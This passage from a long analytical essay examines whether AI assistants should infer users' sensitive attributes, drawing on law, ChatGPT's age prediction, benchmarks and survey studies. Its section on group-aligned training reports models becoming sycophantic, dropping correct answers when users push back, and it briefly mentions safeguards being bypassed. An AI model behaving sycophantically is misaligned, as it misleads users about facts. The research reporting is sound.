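American anti-discrimination law mainly governs decisions, so a model that guesses a user's race and does nothing with the guess would probably not violate it. Recommendations are harder to classify. The Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable to someone because of race, religion, sex or certain other characteristics. It also forbids steering, as when an estate agent shows Black buyers only some neighbourhoods. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. Its implementing regulation extends the ban to businesses that regularly refer applicants to lenders.

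A chatbot that suggests different neighbourhoods or credit cards to men and women, as Gemini did in the field study by Wang and colleagues, acts similarly to an agent or a referrer. It resembles one most closely if the company running it takes a commission from lenders or landlords. If the chatbot answers a general question without such a commission, its answer may be closer to a magazine article.

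Courts have yet to settle several questions such a case would raise. A claimant would have to show that the assistant treated her differently because of her sex, although she has seen only her own answer. The company might argue that it is not a creditor or a housing provider, or that a list of suggestions denies nobody anything. It might also claim the immunity that American law gives websites for content supplied by others, although that immunity fits poorly when the company's own model wrote the text. In a related case in 2022, the Justice Department accused Meta of using protected characteristics to decide who saw housing advertisements, but Meta settled by agreeing to change its system, so no court ruled on the merits. Until courts decide, it would be prudent never to let an inferred identity affect answers about housing or credit.

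### Guessing that a user is a child

ChatGPT's age prediction is the best-known case of a chatbot deliberately inferring a sensitive attribute. OpenAI has used it on consumer accounts since January 2026. A separate model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses.

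If the model predicts that a user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and extreme dieting advice. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer settings. Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed these accounts in a teen version that also includes study tools and parental controls (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). A stated birth date is not decisive, and a later prediction can move an account to the teen version after months on the adult one.

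An adult whom the system places in teen mode keeps her account and receives an email inviting her to prove her age. She does so through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and tells OpenAI only her date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting her age. Users can see their age category in the settings and object to it by email. Verification is not available to every account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in teen mode and resented having to give up more privacy to leave it.

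Even a fairly accurate system would often mistake adults for minors. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the system correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people in teen mode would be adults. Defaulting to the safer settings when unsure raises that share but misses fewer minors. That tradeoff is reasonable if an adult loses only some role play for a day, but less so if she cannot prove her age.

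*ChatGPT for Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) describes the opposite error. Testers for the children's advocacy group posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot's replies acknowledged it. The system that applied the protections did not act on information already in the conversation. The test covered only a few accounts, all in the San Francisco area. A longer history might have produced a different result, but a week is a long time to leave a child without protections when she has stated her age.

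Correctly classifying a user as a teenager helps only as much as the protections that follow. Common Sense Media also ran 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis referral, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The share of answers encouraging the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% before the teen version to 94% after it, but the share naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new settings may not have caused these changes.

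### Ages that the device reports

From 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) requires companies that make operating systems to ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up a device account. Apps then receive a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. According to CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025), developers must request the signal and treat it as the main indicator of age unless they have clear evidence that it is wrong. The law requires no identity document or face scan, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill*. Texas and Utah passed stricter laws that require app stores to verify age and obtain parental consent.

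The California signal gives an assistant the one fact it needs, the user's declared age, without anyone analysing a child's conversations. But people can enter a false age, and a child who borrows her mother's tablet will look like an adult. The clause about clear evidence could matter for chatbots, since a user who repeatedly writes that she is 13 may have provided it. A sensible design would start from the declared age, change it when the user plainly contradicts it, and use subtler signals such as bedtime or vocabulary only as a last resort.

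### Safety that depends on the user's circumstances

Age is one of several facts about a user that can make an ordinary answer dangerous. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such facts matter with PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other sensitive subjects. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with a profile of up to ten attributes. Six models answered every question both with and without the profile. GPT-4o, which was always given the profile, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy, and fit to the user's situation. Its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings in a sample of 350.

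The average safety score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it. The researchers then gave the models one fact at a time in 1,000 scenarios.

| Fact supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Gender | 3.33 |
| Age, or profession | 3.43 |
| Financial situation, or physical health | 3.50 |
| Education | 3.53 |
| Marital status | 3.67 |
| History of self-harm | 3.83 |
| Current emotion | 3.90 |
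| Mental health | 3.97 |

Knowing that a user felt hopeless helped much more than knowing the user's gender. The most useful facts were about the person's current state and past danger, although mental health and self-harm are among the most sensitive things a system could record. The size of the gain is less certain because a third of the score is for fitting the answer to the user's profile, which a model can hardly do without seeing the profile.

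PENGUIN also supplied true facts, so it shows the value of knowing them, not of guessing them. Guessing from scattered traces is unreliable. In *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) hid people's routines, goals and constraints in synthetic phone-app records. They found that cost-effective current models scored below 60% on inferring patterns and on deciding which actions the person's constraints allowed. The models got fewer than 10% of the test cases right in all three runs.

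Wu and colleagues' own remedy is to ask. Their system, RAISE, looks for the set of facts U that makes the answer to a question q safest while asking for no more than B of them:

maximise Safety(q, U), subject to |U| ≤ B

A planner works out good sequences of questions in advance by simulating many conversations. When a real user writes, the system retrieves the sequence for the most similar case and stops asking once it estimates that it has enough information. This method raised the average score by 31.6%, to 3.77, while asking 2.7 questions per user. The best three facts differed between scenarios, and choosing them case by case worked better than always supplying emotion, mental health and history of self-harm. The questions can still be intrusive, and a user may decline to answer.

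Users may also leave out what matters. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, then had another model rate the same answers with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from 5 out of 7 without the description to 3 with it. Adding up to five facts to the user's message did not close the gap, whether they were facts people said they would disclose or facts professionals considered most relevant. Human experts did not check the ratings on a large scale, so the drop is better evidence of a problem than of its exact size. The study also gives little support for inference, since guesses are unlikely to succeed where true facts were not enough.

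Personal information can even make an assistant less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that a model given a user's personal history can treat a harmful request as legitimate because it fits that history. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested AI agents on harmful tasks and found that disclosing a mental health condition often made them refuse more. The effect was modest and unreliable, however, and a simple attempt to bypass the safeguards could cancel it.

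In a crisis, a direct question such as "are you safe right now?" may be more useful than any profile, because the answer gives the assistant the fact it needs without inferring what kind of person is writing. Common Sense Media found that before the teen version of ChatGPT was introduced, nearly all of ChatGPT's answers to prompts that needed a referral included at least one question, often about whether the user felt faint or had taken anything. Afterwards, only 13% did.

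### When an inference is defensible

These cases suggest a narrow exception to the fourth premise of the dilemma, that inferring a sensitive attribute and acting on it wrongs the user. The builder should be able to name a specific danger and show that knowing the attribute reduces it. Giving better answers is too vague a purpose, because it would justify inferring anything. Even then, the system should infer only what it needs to reduce the danger, such as whether a user is under 18 rather than her exact age, or whether she is in danger tonight rather than her psychiatric diagnosis.

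A system that infers a sensitive attribute to protect a user should use the inference only for that protection and keep it no longer than the protection requires. The user must be able to see and correct the inference without revealing much more than the system had guessed.

ChatGPT's age prediction meets some of these conditions. It addresses a stated danger, gives a yes-or-no result, and lets users check their category. Correction is weaker, because an adult may have to submit a face scan to fix a mistake. As for other uses of the prediction, OpenAI's help page promises no advertisements in accounts the system predicts belong to minors, but Common Sense Media found no binding commitment in the company's legal documents.

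Guessing Samira's religion fails the first condition because neither her safety nor her father's depends on it. His safety does depend on whether anyone is in the house while she works nights, and the assistant can ask her that.

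## Estimating how much a person's group reveals about their values

The second premise of the dilemma is that a person's sensitive attributes can stand in for her values. Suppose that 60% of Muslim daughters and 40% of other daughters think relatives should care for an ageing parent themselves, and that the two groups are equally common among an assistant's users. (These figures are invented.) An assistant that guesses Samira's view from her group will be right 60% of the time. Without knowing her group, it would be right 50% of the time, so knowing it improves accuracy by ten percentage points.

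Now suppose the assistant has to infer the group, and does so with 85% accuracy. It will guess her view correctly if it gets the group right and she agrees with most of her group, or if it gets the group wrong and she disagrees with most of it:

0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.57

If the assistant infers a person's group with 85% accuracy, about what GPT-4 achieved on Reddit profiles full of personal details, the gain shrinks to seven percentage points. At 59% accuracy, roughly Kimi K2.6's score for gender on single chats, the assistant would guess the person's view correctly about 52% of the time.

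Better inference would not help much here, because a person's group only weakly predicts their values. If the groups were split 90% to 10%, guessing a person's view from their known group would be right 90% of the time, and guessing from their inferred group would be right 78% of the time, so both the group and the errors in inferring it would matter a great deal. A real difference between groups can also be useless for guessing. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other hold a view, the best guess for everybody is that they hold it.

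### How closely groups and values go together

Surveys suggest that most differences between groups are nearer to 60–40 than to 90–10. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) uses the European Social Survey to check how well a person's age, gender, education, household income and where she places herself between left and right predict her answers. Within countries, the median multiple correlation over 42 questions was 0.21, where 0 means the five facts are useless and 1 means they predict perfectly. Squaring that gives the share of the variation the facts explain, about 4%. The highest correlation was 0.47, for how people felt about their household income, but income was one of the five facts, so that result is weak evidence about values.

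Country seems to reveal more about a person's values than gender, age, education or income does. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares groups in the World Values Survey that differ in only one of these attributes, and reports that answers shift most between countries. *DVMap* (2026), which uses the same survey, describes values as highly dependent on identity because religion, income or occupation predicted some kinds of values better than country did. These results are compatible. The first comparison left out religion and occupation. The second only ranks attributes against each other, so even the best one may predict an individual's answer poorly.

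Group differences in what people want from an AI system also look modest. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, people with a graduate or professional degree were more likely to ask for truthfulness and less likely to ask for politeness, with regression coefficients of about 0.11 in each direction. If these coefficients are differences in probability, the chance of each request differs by about 11 percentage points between people with and without such a degree, which is much too little to decide how to address a particular person.

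### Measuring what a description of a person adds

A correlation measures only straight-line relationships, and only for the attributes a researcher includes. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much any written description of a person helps a language model predict that person's ratings. They trained one version of a model to predict ratings from the question alone and another to predict them from the question plus a description of the person, then compared the two on people who were not in the training data.

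The score for each prediction is its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero, and a confident wrong one has a large loss. The usable information in a description is the average loss without it minus the average loss with it:

I(D → Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, D)

Here X is the question, Y the person's rating, D the description and H the average loss. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 without the description and 0.5 with it. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.69, so the description contains 0.22 nats of information usable by this model (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A better model might extract more from the same description.

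Sorensen and colleagues compared three ways to describe a person. The first listed the person's demographic attributes, and the second gave some of the person's past ratings. The third was a value profile, a list of values and beliefs that another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote after reading those ratings. The table shows the usable information in each description, in nats, for six datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | All demographics | Value profile | Past ratings |
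|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | American survey questions | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Hate speech | Online comments | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| ValuePrism | Whether actions are moral | none collected | 0.286 | 0.305 |
| Habermas | British political questions | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| PRISM | Which chatbot answer is better | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

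Past ratings were generally the most informative to the model, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The Habermas and PRISM datasets have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, so their results are noisy. This probably explains why value profiles were more informative than past ratings in PRISM.

It is no surprise that ratings beat profiles, because Gemini wrote each profile from the ratings alone. In the three large datasets with human raters, profiles kept between 71% and 76% of the usable information. They kept 94% in the fourth large dataset, ValuePrism, whose "raters" are abstract values, rights and duties instead of people.

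The hate speech dataset recorded 18 facts about each rater, including race, gender, political affiliation and the importance of religion. Together they raised the model's accuracy from 70.5% to 70.7%, while the value profile raised it to 74.8% and past ratings to 76.3%. A single past rating contained more usable information than all 18 facts (0.016 nats against 0.003), and the difference was even larger in DICES. This suggests that one relevant answer from Samira could be more useful to an assistant than a full demographic description of her.

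Two other studies found similar results for groups and populations. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that a value profile of a group usually predicts the group's most common answer better than the group's name does. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), simulated respondents matched real surveys more closely when the model received descriptions of values than when it received age, gender, education or nationality. Adding nationality to a description of values helped only a little.

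These tests used multiple-choice answers, but an assistant writes prose. When Sorensen and colleagues tried to predict the reasons that Habermas participants wrote in their own words, past examples improved the predictions, but neither profiles nor demographics improved them significantly. That was their smallest dataset, and past examples also reveal a person's writing style, so it is still unclear how well a profile would guide a long answer.

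### Why political questions are different

In OpinionQA, demographics contained slightly more usable information than value profiles, and nearly all of the demographic information came from politics. Self-described ideology alone provided 0.091 nats, more than four past answers did. Party provided 0.069 nats, religious affiliation 0.022, race 0.004, and sex, income and education 0.002 each.

Ideology is a sensitive attribute, but unlike most demographic attributes, it is also a short statement of values. A person who calls herself conservative has already summed up many of her opinions, so the label naturally predicts her answers to a political survey. Participants also reported their ideology themselves, and a model's guess would be less accurate.

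On OpinionQA, demographics also added information that the profiles had missed. Together, the two provided 0.158 nats, as much information as 32 past answers. Adding demographics to the profile brought no improvement on the hate speech and DICES datasets.

The second premise is therefore roughly true of political opinion when the question is political. These data give it almost no support for race, sex, income and education. Religion may be more like political opinion on subjects where a religion has explicit teaching, such as burial or abortion, but a builder would have to measure this for each subject. Religion is less clearly a guide to whether someone thinks a father should move into a care home, because people of the same faith can disagree for practical as well as moral reasons.

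### Learning about a group or recognising a person

A model may fail to use demographic information because it does not know how groups differ. The simplest way to use such information is to put it in the prompt. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would judge a text, for example whether it was toxic. Adding the person's description to the prompt changed up to 80% of a model's predictions but raised accuracy by at most eight percentage points. Models whose predictions changed more did not gain more accuracy.

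Even when given the actual rater's description, the best models got more than half of the individual ratings wrong. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, predicted 43% of toxicity ratings correctly without the description and 44% with it. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning could change up to 35% of predictions.

Some of the larger gains may have had little to do with demographics. For five of the seven datasets, Beck and colleagues did not know who the raters were, so they used descriptions of people from another dataset. Accuracy sometimes rose anyway, from 76% to 79% on one set of news comments. Each prediction combined the votes of several imagined people, and voting can improve accuracy regardless of who the voters are.

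These models are old, and nobody had trained them for the task. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a newer one, Llama 3 8B, on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. The people rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. One version of the model saw only the text. Others also saw either the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary number identifying the rater.

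When the test used new texts but raters the model had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions. Each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number didn't help substantially further. When the raters were also new, demographics added almost nothing. If the model had learned how age or race relates to people's judgements, that knowledge should have carried over to new people of the same age or race.

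To find out what the model had learned, the researchers split the raters into those with a unique combination of attributes and those who shared a common one. The improvement came mainly from the raters with unique combinations. If a dataset contains only one Asian man in his early sixties with a doctorate, those attributes identify him, so the model can learn how he rates texts without learning anything about Asian men.

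An assistant meeting Samira for the first time is in the same position as the model with new raters, so this result is directly relevant to the premise. The result also shows that a system can seem to benefit from demographics because it has recognised its test users, so evaluators should keep all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set.

The findings are not entirely consistent. In a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identifying numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. The two studies used different datasets and model designs, and nobody has established which difference explains the conflicting results. Orlikowski and colleagues also studied only American raters and four attributes, which did not include religion or politics, so their result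 doesn't contradict the OpinionQA exception.

### Predicting a population and serving one person

Demographics are more useful for a different task. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate how a country's answers to a survey question divide among the options, without training on any survey answers. Their method has several steps:

1. A language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. Age and gender are always included.
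2. A program combines these attributes into groups, using public statistics, and a model removes implausible combinations.
3. A model writes several different perspectives for each group.
4. A model predicts answers from each perspective, and the program averages them within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested this on 2,088 questions in 131 countries with four open models. They measured error by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and real answers, which the field study of ChatGPT and Gemini also used to compare recommendations. The distance was 8% to 26% smaller than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses separately trained models to represent a few broad communities.

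They then ran an ablation, removing one part of the method at a time. Keeping several perspectives but dropping the demographics made the estimates worse in nearly every test, so the demographics did help. How much they helped depended on the subject. In a check with one model, adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the distance by 0.199 on questions about health and the environment, but by only 0.023 on the broader set.

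On the broader set, writing only one perspective per group was the most harmful change. This is evidence against using a group's perspective as a substitute for a person's, because people within a group disagreed too much for one perspective to represent them. Predictions were also less accurate for single groups than for whole countries. With one of the models, the distance from real answers was 0.27 for groups and 0.21 for countries. Some of this gap may come from small survey samples, and errors for different groups can also cancel out in a national average.

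A forecast can be exactly right for a population and still serve individuals badly. If 60% of Muslim daughters favour care by relatives, a council planning home-care services could rely on a forecast of 60%. But an assistant that used the same figure to guess Samira's preference would have a 40% chance of being wrong, and correct guesses about other users would not make up for a wrong guess about her. Wu and colleagues state that their task is not individual prediction and that nobody should use demographic attributes to target individuals.

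Their method could still help a builder decide which views a single answer for everyone should cover.

### Whether a value profile gives the group away

If descriptions of values work better than descriptions of groups, a system might use the values and discard the groups. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried this with 480 people from 12 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. They had a language model summarise each person's answers in a profile with one section on demographics and 13 on subjects such as religion, migration and the economy. In a separate prompt, they then asked the model to answer the survey as that person would.

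With the full profile, 90.78% of the model's answers matched the person's own, compared with 90.54% without the demographic section. On many questions, an answer counted as a match if it was on the same side as the person's, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". More importantly, the model was filling in the same survey from which it had written the profile. Demographics were redundant because the rest of the profile already contained the answers, so this result does not show that values predict new opinions without demographics.

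In a harder test, the model had to predict a person's answers on one subject from everything except the section on that subject. It got 57.4% right with demographics and 54.8% without them, so demographics helped a little when direct evidence was missing. Removing them hurt most on security, where accuracy fell from 71.2% to 58.8%, but on three of the 13 subjects the model did slightly better without them. The demographic section included nationality, so some of the benefit may have come from knowing the person's country.

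The researchers also reversed the task, giving the model only the value sections and asking it for 11 demographic items, including sex, age, education, income and religious affiliation. Average accuracy ranged from 39.5% for the Kenyans to 59.2% for the British. Wang and colleagues conclude that values provide limited information about demographics, but the averages cannot establish this without a chance baseline. Random guesses would be right half the time on sex and about 17% of the time on the six age groups, so an average across the items could be well above chance or no better than it.

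A value profile can reveal one attribute almost perfectly and another not at all. The model named the right country for every German, whereas a random guess among the 12 countries would be right about 8% of the time. It named the right age group for only 10% of the Kenyans, which is worse than chance.

Removing the demographic section did not remove every sensitive attribute. The section on religious values still described the person's religious identity, and the one on political culture placed them on a left-right scale. Values can also reveal politics indirectly. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped OpinionQA participants by value profile alone, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal. In DICES, by contrast, the clusters reflected how much offensive language people tolerated, and cut across age, gender, race, education and country.

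Before substituting a value profile for demographics, a builder should check whether someone could infer each sensitive attribute from the profile more accurately than from the base rate alone. The wording of each entry also matters, because an entry such as "holds traditional Muslim views on family" states a user's religion outright. "Wants relatives to share her father's care" would be at least as useful to the assistant without stating her religion.

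## Answering a user about whom nothing is known

When Samira's first message arrives, the assistant has no past ratings or value profile to work from. This is the usual situation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. According to the first premise of the dilemma, it therefore cannot answer her well. But much of what she needs to know does not depend on her values, and the assistant can handle the rest without guessing them:

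1. Separate the parts of the question that evidence can settle from the parts that depend on what a person cares about.
2. Answer the factual parts as for anyone else in the same circumstances.
3. For the value judgement, set out several views, give conditional advice, or ask one question about the user's priorities.

### Separating facts from value judgements

When a man has got lost near home, some questions about his care are factual, such as whether he is likely to get lost again and how many hours a week somebody would have to be with him. Others are value judgements, such as how much risk to accept so that he can stay in his own house and how much a daughter should give up to look after him.

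Circumstances still matter to the factual part. Samira works nights, so she needs to read about night cover. A sentence belongs in the factual part if it would be just as true and relevant for someone with the same father, house and working hours but different values.

Some ordinary words mix a factual estimate with a value judgement. "It isn't safe to leave him alone" combines an estimate of how likely he is to come to harm with a judgement about how much risk is too much. In a careful answer, the estimate comes first, followed by an explanation that families differ in how much risk they accept for the sake of a relative's freedom.

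OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, similarly distinguishes between kinds of question. On factual questions, such as whether the earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, although it should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Samira's question involves both facts and values, so the assistant has to separate them within one answer.

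### Why the factual part should not follow the user

Suppose Samira's brother wants their father to move into a care home, and asks the same assistant. If it plays down the danger of their father spending nights alone to Samira and exaggerates it to her brother, the two will argue from different facts. Samira also needs the warning more, because she is more likely to keep him at home.

Language models have long tended to tell users what they want to hear. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* that research in 2023 and 2024 traced this to preference data that rewards agreement, and that later studies found stored memories of the user made it worse. They tested what else changes when developers train a model to match a group's opinions.

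The researchers used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. From survey answers, they built pairs of replies. The preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for a different option. They then adapted each model to each group in three ways, producing 156 adapted models. The first method only named the group in the prompt. The second trained the model on the preferred replies alone. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained it to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

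The sycophancy tests contained no hint of the user's group, so any change had to come from the adaptation. In one test, the user hinted at a wrong answer or doubted the right one on about 1,000 questions. In another, the user replied to each of 1,000 answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A third used forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. It measured how far the model affirmed the poster, accepted the poster's account and hedged.

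DPO raised the share of new survey questions on which a model preferred its group's most common answer from about 40% to 47%. Accuracy did not fall across the board. Misleading hints lowered the DPO models' accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, but this includes any drop the hints would have caused in the original models. The size of the drop did not depend reliably on the group, but the models' response to "Are you sure?" did. The table shows how often the DPO models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

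| Model | Trained on Democrats' views | Trained on Republicans' views |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.4% | 7.5% |

Compared with the original models, those trained on Democrats' views gave up fewer correct answers in all four cases, while those trained on Republicans' views became no more resistant. The experiment therefore shows that training on opinions can unintentionally change how firmly a model keeps to facts, with effects that differ by group. It does not show that matching a group's opinions makes a model less accurate in general. The training method also mattered. With misleading hints, OLMo lost 11.9 points after training on preferred replies alone and 4.2 after DPO. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance in training may explain some of the differences between groups.

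Opinions also carried over into personal advice. In one forum post, a man had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, then quarrelled with his supervisor about his breaks. A model trained on Democrats' views assured him that he was not the bad guy, while one trained on Republicans' views stressed workplace policy. The most similar training item was a survey question about cutting work hours for family, on which the two groups' most common answers differed. The similarity does not prove that this item caused the replies. But if a builder trained an assistant this way for Samira's supposed group, it could give her a survey majority's view of family duty as advice about her own father.

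A user's stated belief can also narrow the range of views in an answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims people made in natural online discussions, and reports that coverage of those claims drops once the user's belief is known. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) says this method uses a model to judge which groups of opinions each answer expresses. A builder can check this more simply by sending the same question with and without a stated belief and comparing the facts and options in the two answers.

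### Three ways to handle the value judgement

In the care-home case, an assistant that sets out several views might write: "Some families believe children should look after a parent themselves for as long as they can. Others give priority to what he would have chosen, even if that means more risk or a move he once said he would accept." This answer suits someone who wants to think the question through, but it leaves Samira to work out what each view means for a daughter who works nights.

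The assistant can give Samira conditional advice: "If keeping him at home matters most to you, you could start with the nights you work and find out which relatives could sleep there. If it matters most that he lives as he would have chosen, you could start with what he said about care before he became ill, and ask him what he wants now." Samira can follow whichever suggestion fits without telling the assistant which one she chose, so it has nothing to infer or store.

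The assistant should word the conditions carefully, because a phrase like "If you're willing to put him in a home" makes one choice sound like a failure of love. The list may also leave out what matters most to her, such as keeping her job or protecting her own health, so the assistant should invite her to name something else.

The assistant could instead ask, "What matters most to you: that family look after him, that he keeps as much say as possible, or something else?" This is much better than asking whether she is religious, which would collect a sensitive attribute without showing what she thinks of care homes.

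These forms combine well. A good first reply to Samira would deal with the nights, give two or three conditional lines, and end with the question. Helen could get the same conditions with different facts, because her father keeps trying to drive. The danger to other people on the road doesn't depend on how highly she values his independence, so a warning about it belongs in the factual part.

### How much of the range models cover

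An answer for everyone works only if it includes the views that people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had people judge whether their own views were there. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three of 60 questions about politics or personal values, wrote down a view, and rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they represented it. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and a program grouped those who voted alike. A view counted as covered if the people in its group gave the answer an average of at least 4:

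coverage = views covered / views found

The program found six views on gun control. An answer that represented only two of them, support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each view were weighted by the share of participants who held it, the same answer would score 0.66.

The average score was 0.39, and the best model, DeepSeek V3, scored 0.42. Answers that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 0.17. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. The scores may be low partly because the standard is demanding, since someone who finds her view in a single sentence may not feel that the answer represents her.

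Rankings also depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the political questions and second lowest on the questions about work, family, religion and personal values, while DeepSeek V3 did the reverse. A builder whose users ask about ageing parents therefore can't rely on a test about gun control. Some of the models are also out of date. OpenAI retired o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

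Because human studies are slow, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking were human. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first in the predicted ranking, although people placed it seventh. An automated judge may help with early tests, but it should not be the basis for the final decision.

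Wu and Bodhwani add that the score depends on who proposed the views and who judged them. An all-American panel, for example, may miss views on family care that are common elsewhere. Wu and Bodhwani also say that automated judgments need to be checked against human ones, particularly on views unfamiliar to the automated judge.

### Whether people accept a balanced answer

Coverage can always rise if an answer adds another view, but readers may like the answer less. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured approval instead. They call an answer neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides and wins it equally. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer y, the neutral answer is

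y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

An answer can be chosen only if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Without this restriction, an answer that everybody hated would count as neutral.

The study covered 20 contested American issues, with 200 prompts from Reddit posts and 1,600 answers. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each. The "balanced" answers had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

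| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

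People approved of the balanced answer almost as much as of one that took their side. These figures also show how accurate a guess would have to be before tailoring paid off. Suppose an assistant guesses a conservative user's side correctly with probability p and argues for the side it guessed. Her expected approval exceeds that of the balanced answer only if

0.74p + 0.47(1 − p) > 0.68

which requires p to be above 0.78. The threshold for liberals is the same. An assistant that guessed from a group split 60–40 on the issue would do worse than one that didn't guess, even if it identified every user's group correctly.

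This is good evidence against the first premise, at least for political questions. It is weaker evidence in Samira's case, because participants rated answers to other people's questions and did not have to act on them. Some issues, such as abortion, were also harder. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer on abortion went from favoring their side to being balanced, and some participants objected to the other side appearing at all.

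### What an answer for everyone costs

Such answers tend to be long. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that alignment training already shifts models towards longer answers, which combine what the model would have said over several attempts before that training. The short paragraphs in the balanced answers suggest a reasonable limit on length. Two or three views, each with its practical consequence, will usually help Samira more than eight.

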